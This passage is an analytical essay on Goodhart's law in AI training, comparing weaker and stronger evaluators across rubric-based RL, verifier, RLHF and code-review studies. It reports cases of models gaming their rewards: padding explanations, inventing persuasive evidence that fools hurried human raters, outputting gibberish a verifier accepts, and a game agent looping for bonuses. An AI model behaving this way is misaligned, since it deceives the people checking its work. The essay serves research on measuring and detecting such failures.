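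Goodhart's law describes what happens when someone acts on a measure. The relative definition captures this by requiring that a search for higher A scores led from π_s to π_t. The search could be reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling or repeated rewriting of a prompt, as in Wahi's example.

One also has to be reasonably sure that the search caused the change. Neth raises this problem for proxies in general, since a natural disaster or an adversary can make things worse even while the proxy is helping. In an experiment, a more likely cause is a change in the reference evaluator. If B is a panel of people who become stricter during a project, B's average score will fall even if the outputs stay the same. Having the panel score the starting policy again at the end would reveal this.

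### Why the two scales matter

The strong form doesn't require A and B to use the same units. Changing B's units or zero point cannot turn a fall in its average into a rise. The weak form is much more sensitive to units because it subtracts one score from the other. If A rises from 0 to 10 while B rises from 0 to 2, A's lead grows by 8. If B is instead recorded in units a tenth of the size, the same outputs raise B from 0 to 20, and A's lead shrinks by 10.

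Wahi suggests subtracting the initial gap, which corrects for a difference in zero points. If A always gives five points more than B, the gap never changes. But if A always gives twice B's score, the gap grows with every real improvement. The two evaluators rank all outputs identically in both cases, so optimising A also optimises B, yet the weak form would classify the second case as a failure.

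One remedy is to convert both evaluators' scores to a measure that means the same thing for each. In the Reddit experiment, researchers could use the reward model's scores to predict how often labelers would prefer the new summaries, then compare that prediction with the actual rate. Another remedy is to divide each evaluator's scores by their standard deviation over the starting policy's outputs, which removes the problem of the doubled score.

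Even on a common scale, the weak form is easy to satisfy. Suppose that A and B are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and that someone picks answers two standard deviations above average on A. On average, these answers will be 1.6 standard deviations above average on B. A's score has risen by 0.4 standard deviations more than B's, although the answers are also much better by B's standard. This is regressional Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, with B in place of their true goal. The weak form shows that A overestimates the improvement, but the strong form is needed to show that optimisation has made the answers worse according to B.

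### Steiner's objection to true values

An experimenter might leave out the true objective because nobody can observe it. Charlie Steiner has a more radical reason, that it may not exist. In a series of posts that ends with *Goodhart*, Steiner argues that humans are physical systems, and that reading values off a physical system always requires choosing what counts as part of the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend their preferences to circumstances they have never faced. Different reasonable choices give different values, and nothing in the person's brain determines which choice is correct.

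Steiner calls the usual picture Absolute Goodhart because it compares a proxy with people's "True Values". Relative Goodhart replaces the proxy with one model of a person's values, and the True Values with other reasonable models of the same person. The familiar mechanisms still apply. For example, Extremal Goodhart becomes the tendency of optimisation to reach unusual situations where the models no longer agree.

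The two pictures look the same on easy problems. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding its score, and the boat circled to collect bonuses, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Every sensible model of the programmers implies that they wanted the boat to finish, so talking about what they truly wanted causes no error here.

The two pictures lead to different choices when the models conflict. Steiner imagines ten models of somebody's taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. If exactly one model were correct, and each were equally likely to be it, the expected rating would be about 102 and the person should try the meal. Steiner thinks an AI should avoid it. On this view, the disagreement shows that the meal lies outside the range in which the person's preferences are well defined, and the extreme rating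 is no evidence that the person would love it.

Steiner's theory differs from a relative definition with stronger and weaker evaluators. Steiner compares ways of interpreting people, whereas the experiments compare scores for outputs. One could still turn any model of someone's values into an evaluator. More importantly, Steiner's comparison is nearly symmetric. It gives some extra weight to models that people find obvious when they reason in words, and to people's own views about how they want to be modelled, but it doesn't rank the models from weaker to stronger. When two models diverge, the remedy is to stay where they agree. In the tiered version, B is the stronger evaluator, so the divergence is A's failure and the remedy is to repair A.

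The tiers matter because, without them, the strong form can also count an apparent improvement as a Goodhart failure. Suppose a developer optimises a model's medical answers against a panel of specialists, and checks the results with a hurried grader who likes short, confident replies. The specialists' score rises and the grader's score falls. If the roles of A and B depend only on which score the developer optimised, this is a Goodhart failure, although most people would say the answers had improved. A Texas school could have defended its results similarly by arguing that its NAEP scores didn't reflect real progress because students don't try hard on a test that doesn't count. To reject that defence, one has to claim that NAEP is the better test.

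Steiner's caution also has a drawback. Staying where all reasonable models agree would rule out some changes that people would welcome after more thought and that a stronger evaluator could in principle identify.

### Is the true objective only a best case?

A commenter on Steiner's first post argued that the usual form of Goodhart's law never needed true values to exist. The commenter read the law as an impossibility result and wrote that "when proving an impossibility, the more you assume the better". Even if people have definite values and a proxy comes close to them, optimising the proxy still goes wrong. If people have no definite values, the difficulty gets worse, or at least changes.

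This is a good defence of using the true objective in a warning. It is less helpful for telling whether a particular training run has gone wrong, because assuming for the sake of argument that true values exist does not measure them. Steiner replied that the post was mostly arguing against the naive picture in which people have a utility function and one can check an AI's results against it. For Steiner, the big question was how to talk formally about misalignment without such a unique standard.

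It is also doubtful that definite true values are the best case in every respect. A single exact target is easier to describe than a vague one, but it may be harder to hit. Steiner hopes that an AI only has to land somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that could reasonably be attributed to people. If so, the problem is less difficult without a unique target, and an impossibility argument that relied on the target being tiny would no longer apply.

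This dispute does not affect the theorem about hackable pairs, which is as close to an impossibility result as anything in this literature. The theorem holds for any two reward functions, so its proof applies unchanged when both are fallible evaluators.

### How much truth do the formal results need?

Neth gives a more detailed answer by studying proxies that leave out something of value. Neth builds on a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that maximising such a proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, such as beauty when only happiness is maximised. Whether this is bad depends on the true utility function, which gives the value of each state of the world. Neth examines three conditions under which it would be bad.

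Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition, Compactness, holds if, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, one can't go on trading beauty for happiness forever without utility dropping below that level. The condition requires a utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Neth finds it too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth also finds it too weak because it shows only that utility would fall if the neglected feature could sink low enough, not that it will fall.

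Neth prefers a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if the current world has some of a neglected feature and is better than every feasible state with the minimum of that feature. In the earlier example, a person who starts with three units each of happiness and beauty has a total of 6, while no feasible state without beauty is worth more than about 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds, and maximising happiness eventually leaves the person worse off. The condition fails for someone who starts with two units of each, because their total is 4.

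Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse. Minimal Balance, the least demanding condition, requires only that none of the best states has every neglected feature at its minimum. It holds from both starting points but implies only that maximising the proxy will miss the best outcome.

These results make the relative definition more plausible, because an evaluator can provide a ranking. If B ranks the present state above every feasible state without beauty, then maximising happiness will eventually produce a state that B ranks below the present one, whether or not B is right about beauty.

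Neth adds that the ranking may be incomplete, which also helps with Steiner's problem. Several models of a person's values might differ on most things but all rank the present world above every feasible world without beauty. The comparisons they share would form an incomplete ranking, which would be enough for Actual Balance. One can therefore show that a proxy fails by the standard of every reasonable model without deciding which model is correct.

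Neth's main model leaves out uncertainty, but experiments average scores over many outputs, so they need somewhat more than a ranking. Suppose B gives two answers from an earlier policy 5 points each, and two answers from a later policy 0 and 11. The average rises from 5 to 5.5. Taking the square root of each score would keep the four answers in the same order, but the average would fall from about 2.24 to 1.66. Whether the run shows the strong form of Goodhart failure therefore depends on how much better an 11 is than a 5. The evaluator has to supply that information, because a ranking doesn't contain it.

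### What the relative definition leaves open

Someone who uses the tiered version has to explain why B is stronger than A. The explanation has to rest on something one can check, such as whether B has more information than A or can find A's mistakes. It can't be that B's verdicts are closer to what people really want, because that would put the true objective back into the definition.

If developers optimise against the strongest evaluator they have, they have no reference evaluator left to serve as B. The definition then doesn't settle whether Goodhart failure has occurred, however strange the outputs become. Yet people do seem to recognise failure in such cases. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the larger reward model was the true reward, and they still concluded that enough optimisation could hack it. They can't have learned this from its scores alone, since a successful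 hack would only have raised those scores.

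## What do stronger evaluators find after training against weaker ones?

Several experiments roughly fit the relative definition of Goodhart failure. In the most detailed one, a language model graded the answers during training, and a panel of stronger models graded them again as a check.

### Marking answers against a rubric

Many questions have no answer that a program can check, so some developers train models against rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for an answer to one question, such as naming at least three symptoms, and gives each a weight. A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

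Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the verifier, and others used the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results by applying the same rubrics to the same answers. The researchers treat the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". In a comparison before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science.

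Since both sides used the same rubrics, any gap between their scores came from how they applied them. Mahmoud and colleagues measured it with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions, and the researchers listed the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. Then

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

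If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40 per cent. A credit that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploitation, so the measure is conservative.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions against GPT-4o-mini, showed much the same rise as the smaller model.

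The high starting values show that GPT-4o-mini was a poor judge from the beginning. The climb is better evidence of Goodhart's law, but it could mean either that bad credits became more common or that genuine improvements ran out, so that bad credits made up more of what was left. The panel's scores suggest that improvements did run out. In medicine, the panel's average score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about halfway through training and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising almost to the end. This last stretch is a mild case of the strong form of Goodhart failure, although the model still finished well above its starting point.

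GPT-4.1, which was neither a training verifier nor a panel member, also marked the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The model trained against GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25 per cent, but the scores in their table give 19.) The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The decline is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the panel, although HealthBench also relies on a language model applying a rubric. Each configuration had only one training run.

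The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no second evaluator. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap should narrow as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, it stopped improving partway through training, about when the panel's score peaked. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training, though the researchers relied on the panel to show that it worked.

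### Is the panel really stronger?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' decisions with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker evaluator. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members, so the experts' labels give little reason to assume the panel is right when it rejects a fifth of that verifier's new credits. The experts had also marked answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been optimised against either verifier.

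Examining the disputed cases is another way to decide which evaluator is right. The researchers sorted 53,447 of them into three groups of similar size. In the first, a criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In the second, the verifier gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the third, it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many cases as GPT-OSS-120B, with nearly the same split among the three groups.

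A reader could check mistakes of this kind without knowing what an ideal answer looks like. For example, if a criterion asks for three symptoms and the answer gives two, the verifier was wrong to credit it. However, GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote the explanations used for this sorting, and it was instructed to identify why the verifier "was fooled". It had no option to mark the verifier as correct, so the exercise could not reveal the panel's own mistakes.

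### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then used the same three panel models as judges, with and without the rubric. The judges compared answers from the original model with answers from the medical model trained against GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

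The judges without the rubric also gave ratings from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

A plausible explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including something, such as a fact or a safety warning. This made up about 90 per cent of their weight, while less than 9 per cent rewarded avoiding something, such as a false statement. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can go wrong. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. The evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with rebalanced rubrics.

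This result counts against ranking all evaluators on a single scale from weaker to stronger. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel can be ranked on one scale when they all judge whether an answer meets a given criterion. Removing the rubric changes the task to judging which answer is better overall. The models are the same in both cases, so differences in their ability can't explain the reversal. A ranking therefore has to treat each model and its instructions as a unit, and two sets of instructions may have no obvious order.

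Whether the training run failed depends on which evaluation is used as the reference. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B improved throughout when the panel scored it with the rubric, but it showed the strong form of Goodhart failure, by a wide margin, when the same panel scored it without the rubric.

The judges without the rubric rated overall quality, which sounds closer to what patients want, but they are not necessarily the strongest evaluators because they had detailed instructions too. They had to pay special attention to factual errors and rate correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. Longer answers have more chances to contain errors. As answers to the same question satisfied more of the rubric, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. A judge told to consider the error rate might have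 rated the trained model higher on correctness, though probably not on conciseness.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench questions, where the physicians' criteria give more weight to avoiding mistakes (22.5 per cent). Among 718 questions with a clear winner both ways, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68 per cent, and judges without it preferred the original on 57 per cent.

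Judging with and without the rubric led to different conclusions about whether to train at all, but both showed that GPT-4o-mini was a worse verifier to train against than GPT-OSS-120B. Without the rubric, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

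### When a program can compute the truth

When two fallible evaluators diverge, either may be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a task small enough for a program to work out every answer. The task concerns access rules, which allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, and for each one the program can find every minimal set of features that settles the decision whatever the values of the others.

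A 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible. The exact score rewards citing features that matter and penalises citing ones that don't. The researchers built seven flawed verifiers, trained the model against each for 150 steps, and calculated the exact score of every answer during training. Before this training, the model's exact score was 0.731 on rules it had not trained on. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

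| Verifier used in training | What it rewards | Its scores by the end | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (for comparison) | Citing the right features and no others | Correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to settle the decision | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Citing the features that matter, with no penalty for extras | Too high | 0.692 |
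| Outcome only | Stating the right decision | Too high | 0.714 |
| Noisy | As exact, but misreads each feature 15 per cent of the time | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Out of date | As exact, but with one rule missing | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | As exact, but treats some similar features as one | About right | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | As exact, but a model identifies the cited features | About right | 0.865 |

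The model overoptimized the sufficiency verifier, whose score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. It had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. The outcome-only verifier failed because the model already stated nearly every decision correctly. All its answers soon earned the maximum score, so it had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

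When the truth is known, we can tell whether a verifier scores too high or too low. The out-of-date verifier scored the trained model more than 0.3 too low, yet the model improved about as much as with the exact verifier. A developer who used that verifier as the reference for another training run would have found a gap between proxy and reference even if the proxy was right, and could not have told from the relative definition alone that the reference was wrong.

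When the truth is known, researchers can also test a verifier before training. Arunkumar and colleagues estimated how often each verifier would prefer the worse of two explanations. The outcome-only verifier did so 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 21 per cent for the sufficiency verifier. Within the original set of runs, these ranking errors predicted the eventual harm fairly well, especially when combined with how often training had anything to learn from. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much harm as those that scored too low.

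The damage was smaller in other set-ups. In the original runs, a model trained against the sufficiency verifier ended 0.218 below one trained against the exact verifier. In ten repetitions with different software, models and settings, the shortfall ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 and exceeded two standard errors in seven.

The program computes which features matter, but even the exact score depends on how the researchers chose to weigh a missing feature against a superfluous one. On real access rules, the model from the sufficiency run, which padded its explanations, got the highest combined score of any model, 0.779 against 0.728 for the untrained one, although the margins of error overlapped. The researchers regard this as hidden damage because the model had low precision, meaning that many of the features it cited were irrelevant. Someone who cared mainly about not missing a relevant feature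 might disagree.

### When the weaker evaluators are people

Padding is easy to detect by counting features, but some failures look unremarkable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models trained against language-model judges of maths problems learned to exploit the judges with "ordinary wrong solutions". People can also accept a wrong answer that looks right, especially when they are in a hurry.

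In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes weaker and stronger evaluators more likely to disagree. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and the reference was an answer key from three to five people with no time limit. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and the reference was a set of about 34 tests per problem.

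The training reward was a proxy for the raters' approval. For reading, it came from a reward model trained either on human judgments of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. For programming, a program earned it by passing the two simplest tests, because raters tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Training reward | Rise in raters' approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after training |
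|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The raters used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a rater wrote.

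This experiment has three tiers of evaluation, from weakest to strongest: the training reward, the timed raters, and the answer key. Training raised both the reward and the raters' approval rate, so a developer who used the raters as the reference would have seen a success. The gap, which appears only against the answer key, is the weak form of Goodhart failure, because correctness stayed roughly level while approval rose.

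A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on how typical the result is. It reports that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages, so training could reward an argument only for sounding right.

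Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, while in the original it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the work with human raters. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of the design, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either.

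Raters did accept more wrong answers from those trained models, and the criticism doesn't change that finding. But the relative definition requires the proxy to correlate with the reference before optimisation starts, and a reward model that isn't given the passage may not meet that condition. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hurried people can miss a decline that a better-informed evaluator would catch, but weaker evidence that ordinary training causes such a decline.

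Chandna and colleagues accept in general that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases one kind of error, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. To a first approximation, this happens if the original model's agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than its other answers. Bias in the human comparisons used to train the reward model can create that difference. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent, while misleading language became more common.

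### Code that passes its tests

Software developers routinely evaluate changes in two stages. Automated tests check whether a change works, then the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems, uses only the tests.

The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by AI models, about nine in ten of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the sample, had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about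 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Newer models may do better.

The reasons for rejection resemble the two problems that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Some changes did not fix the fault or broke other code, so the tests missed faults they were meant to detect. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests were not designed to assess. An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found mostly the second problem. METR's staff reviewed 15 changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged none ready to use. Three of the four that had passed the tests had no fault in their core function, but they lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

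Neither the maintainers nor the tests are fully reliable. In METR's study, the maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI, explaining why it no longer uses SWE-bench Verified, describes a problem whose tests reject many valid solutions by requiring a function with a particular name. However, in METR's small check of changes that had failed the tests, the maintainers found valid solutions for only one problem out of 27.

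METR's comparison shows a gap between two evaluators but doesn't by itself show a Goodhart failure, because METR didn't train any model against the tests. If developers have been optimising for tests like these, the gap should widen with each generation of models. The success rate according to maintainers did grow more slowly than the rate according to the tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no widening.

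## What makes one evaluator stronger than another?

METR trusted maintainers more than tests, and Mahmoud and colleagues ranked three frontier models above GPT-4o-mini as evaluators. Both choices look sensible, but anyone using the relative definition has to justify them without appealing to the true objective.

### Size, time and money

An evaluator's size is the easiest thing to check, and experimenters rely on it when they use a very large reward model as the gold standard. Some evidence supports this. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compared judges with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from one model family and found that accuracy on several judging tests rose steadily with size.

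Size is a poorer guide to other qualities that developers want from a judge. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much verdicts change when someone rewords the judge's instructions. Three models from a newer family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement with size. In *EvoLM* (2026), judges of different sizes helped to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The judges' accuracy on the JudgeBench test rose from 34.0 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 62.3 per cent at 14 billion. But the 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best trained model, with an average score of 69.3 per cent, while larger judges produced models scoring between 66.5 and 69.0. The margin is small, so the larger judges may have done no real harm, but their extra accuracy did not produce a better model.

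A developer could instead have an evaluator reason for longer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested this on models that solve problems, which is not quite the same as judging. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens (word fragments), then fell to 70.3 per cent at about 16,000 tokens. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that adding a second judge to review the first cost more and made the verdicts worse.

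### More information

Information is a more promising basis for ranking evaluators, because it would explain why one does better than another. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model revised its responses over three rounds, guided by a judge's reports. With a "blind" judge, which lacked information it needed, the share of responses that met their requirements fell from 85.1 to 68.3 per cent. With an informed judge, it rose by 7.5 percentage points. The blind judge's reports were worse than no reports, since the share reached 89.9 per cent when the model revised without any.

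However, an evaluator can have the right information and still use it poorly. Two variants of the informed judge also did no better than having no report. One gave a single verdict instead of combining three, as the standard version did, and the other acted only on defects that two versions of the judge had both reported.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) reports a more striking case, in which a language model scored summaries of news articles. Without the context, human-written summaries averaged 0.117, while "conspiracy theory" summaries, which contained invented information, averaged 0.777. With the context, the scores were 0.234 and 0.703. The human-written summaries may have deserved low scores, since Stiennon and colleagues had also found news highlights to be poor summaries, but giving higher scores to summaries with invented information is harder to defend.

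### The Blackwell order

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell gave an exact sense in which one source of information can be better than another. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and evaluator B gives the correct verdict 90 per cent of the time in either case. Evaluator A repeats B's verdict, except that one time in four, at random, A reverses it. A is then correct with probability

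0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

A's verdict is B's verdict plus noise, which statisticians call a garbling, so B is more informative than A in Blackwell's sense. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a paper on expert advice, uses the same idea to model a "quack", who sees only a garbled version of the expert's signal.

Blackwell proved that B is more informative than A exactly when B is at least as useful for every possible decision. Suppose a developer gains 1 point by releasing a right answer, loses 1 by releasing a wrong one, and gets nothing for withholding it. Releasing whatever B passes earns 0.4 points per answer on average, and releasing whatever A passes earns 0.2. If the developer instead loses 3 points for a wrong answer, using B still earns 0.3, but using A earns nothing, because withholding every answer is better than releasing the ones A passes. No choice of gains and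 losses makes A more useful than B.

Many pairs of evaluators can't be ranked this way. Suppose evaluator C never passes a wrong answer but rejects 40 per cent of the right ones. C is correct only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 for B. But adding noise to B's verdicts can't produce C's, because B passes some wrong answers, and random changes can't reject all of those without also rejecting every right answer B passes. Adding noise to C's verdicts can't produce B's either. If passing a wrong answer loses 1 point, B is worth 0.4 and C is worth 0.3. If it loses 20, B is worth nothing and C is still worth 0.3.

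*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs that check mathematical answers by fixed rules. More than 99 per cent of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14 per cent of right answers on average. They struggle when a right answer is written differently from the answer key, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Language models can recognise many of these answers, but they also accept more wrong ones, so neither kind of checker is better for every purpose.

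Other work has extended the order or found limits to it. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) compares sources over many independent repetitions, which ranks some pairs that the original order leaves unranked. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that the order can rank two predictors without measuring how much better one of them is. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies the order to groups of language models and shows that any way of combining their information is a garbling of all of it together. For example, a panel's majority vote may be better than one member's verdict, but it can't be more informative than the full list of verdicts.

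The order still depends on the true objective. B's 90 per cent is how often B correctly judges whether an answer is right, and the noise that turns B into A has to be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

One exception is when A's verdict can be calculated from B's, because A is then a garbling of B whatever the truth turns out to be. For example, if the training reward uses two tests of a program and a developer later runs 30 tests that include those two, the full list of 30 results is at least as informative as the two results. We can tell this without knowing which programs really work. But the guarantee doesn't cover a single verdict that requires a program to pass all 30 tests, since one faulty test could reject every working program. It also can't rank maintainers against tests, because neither verdict can be calculated from the other.

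### Agreement and resistance to manipulation

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of a trusted reference. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would consider acceptable. But using those scores to choose the best of four answers captured only 21 per cent of the gain over random choice that perfect choices would have brought.

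Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get better answers than others. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave two answers the same score about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare answers directly in pairs, it captured 61 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 21 per cent for separate scores on the same pairs. Agreement with a reference therefore depends on which comparisons are counted, and it does not explain why the reference should be trusted.

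A judge that agrees well with a reference may stop doing so once a model is optimised against it. Huang and colleagues trained a small verifier on labelled examples to recognise right answers that the rule-based program had rejected. The share it recognised rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and it was also right more often when it accepted an answer. They then used it in reinforcement learning, and after about 450 steps the model being trained had begun to answer with a single bracket or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The reward surged, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers eventually fell steeply. The original verifier had done worse on the labelled examples, but training a model against it led to no such collapse.

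Ranking evaluators by how well they resist manipulation would give the right result here, but not in general. An evaluator that gives every answer the same score can't be manipulated at all. Huang and colleagues found a less extreme example when they tried various tricks on verifiers. None of the main ones fooled a small verifier called xVerify-0.5B more than 0.4 per cent of the time, while two of them fooled another, called general-verifier, more than 20 per cent of the time. Yet general-verifier recognised 86 per cent of the right answers that the rule-based program had missed, and xVerify-0.5B only 62 per cent. (A larger xVerify model did fairly well on both measures.)

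An evaluator's resistance to exploitation also depends on the model being trained against it. The original small verifier accepted answers consisting of empty symbols 24 per cent of the time, but no model exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models they trained weren't strong enough to do so.

### Giving way to reasons

The two evaluators could also settle between themselves which is stronger. If A looks at B's reasons and agrees that B was right, A has in effect accepted B as the stronger evaluator. Some disputes in the rubric experiment, such as those over a missing symptom, would probably end this way.

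Bad reasons can also persuade weak evaluators. Huang and colleagues tested models by adding explanations to wrong answers, among other tricks. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics accepted these answers 61.6 per cent of the time, while a general model with 72 billion parameters never did. If persuading an evaluator were enough to count as a stronger one, whoever wrote the misleading explanations would rank above the smaller model. Similarly, the hurried raters studied by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers after training had made the arguments for those answers more convincing.

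A's agreement after an explanation is better evidence if A would have rejected a bad explanation. Checking this requires testing A on answers already known to be wrong, which again requires a trusted answer key.

### Deference to experts

Philosophers who study expertise ask when one person should adopt another's opinions. On the simplest account, B is an expert for A if A would adopt whatever opinion B turned out to have. Suppose A thinks a proof is 60 per cent likely to be correct and then learns that B's figure is 90. A defers to B if A's figure becomes 90, and would have become 20 if B had said 20. For scores, the condition is

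E_A(X | B's verdict is b) = b

where X is the quality of the output and E_A(X | …) is A's expectation of it after learning B's verdict. If A would move only from 60 to 75 per cent, A gives B's opinion some weight but does not fully defer.

This ranking depends only on A's opinions, so it doesn't require a record of how often B has been right. It can also vary by subject. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Similarly, a developer might defer to a panel on whether an answer meets a rubric's criteria, but not on which answer is better overall. The panel's verdicts on overall quality reversed once it no longer had the rubric.

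The simple condition fails when experts may be unsure of their own expertise. Suppose there are two possibilities, a and b, which A thinks are equally likely. A also knows that the expert will assign a probability of 90 per cent to a if a is true, and 20 per cent if b is true. If A learns that the expert's figure is 90 per cent, A should be certain that a is true. A therefore doesn't adopt the expert's figure, even though the expert is clearly worth consulting.

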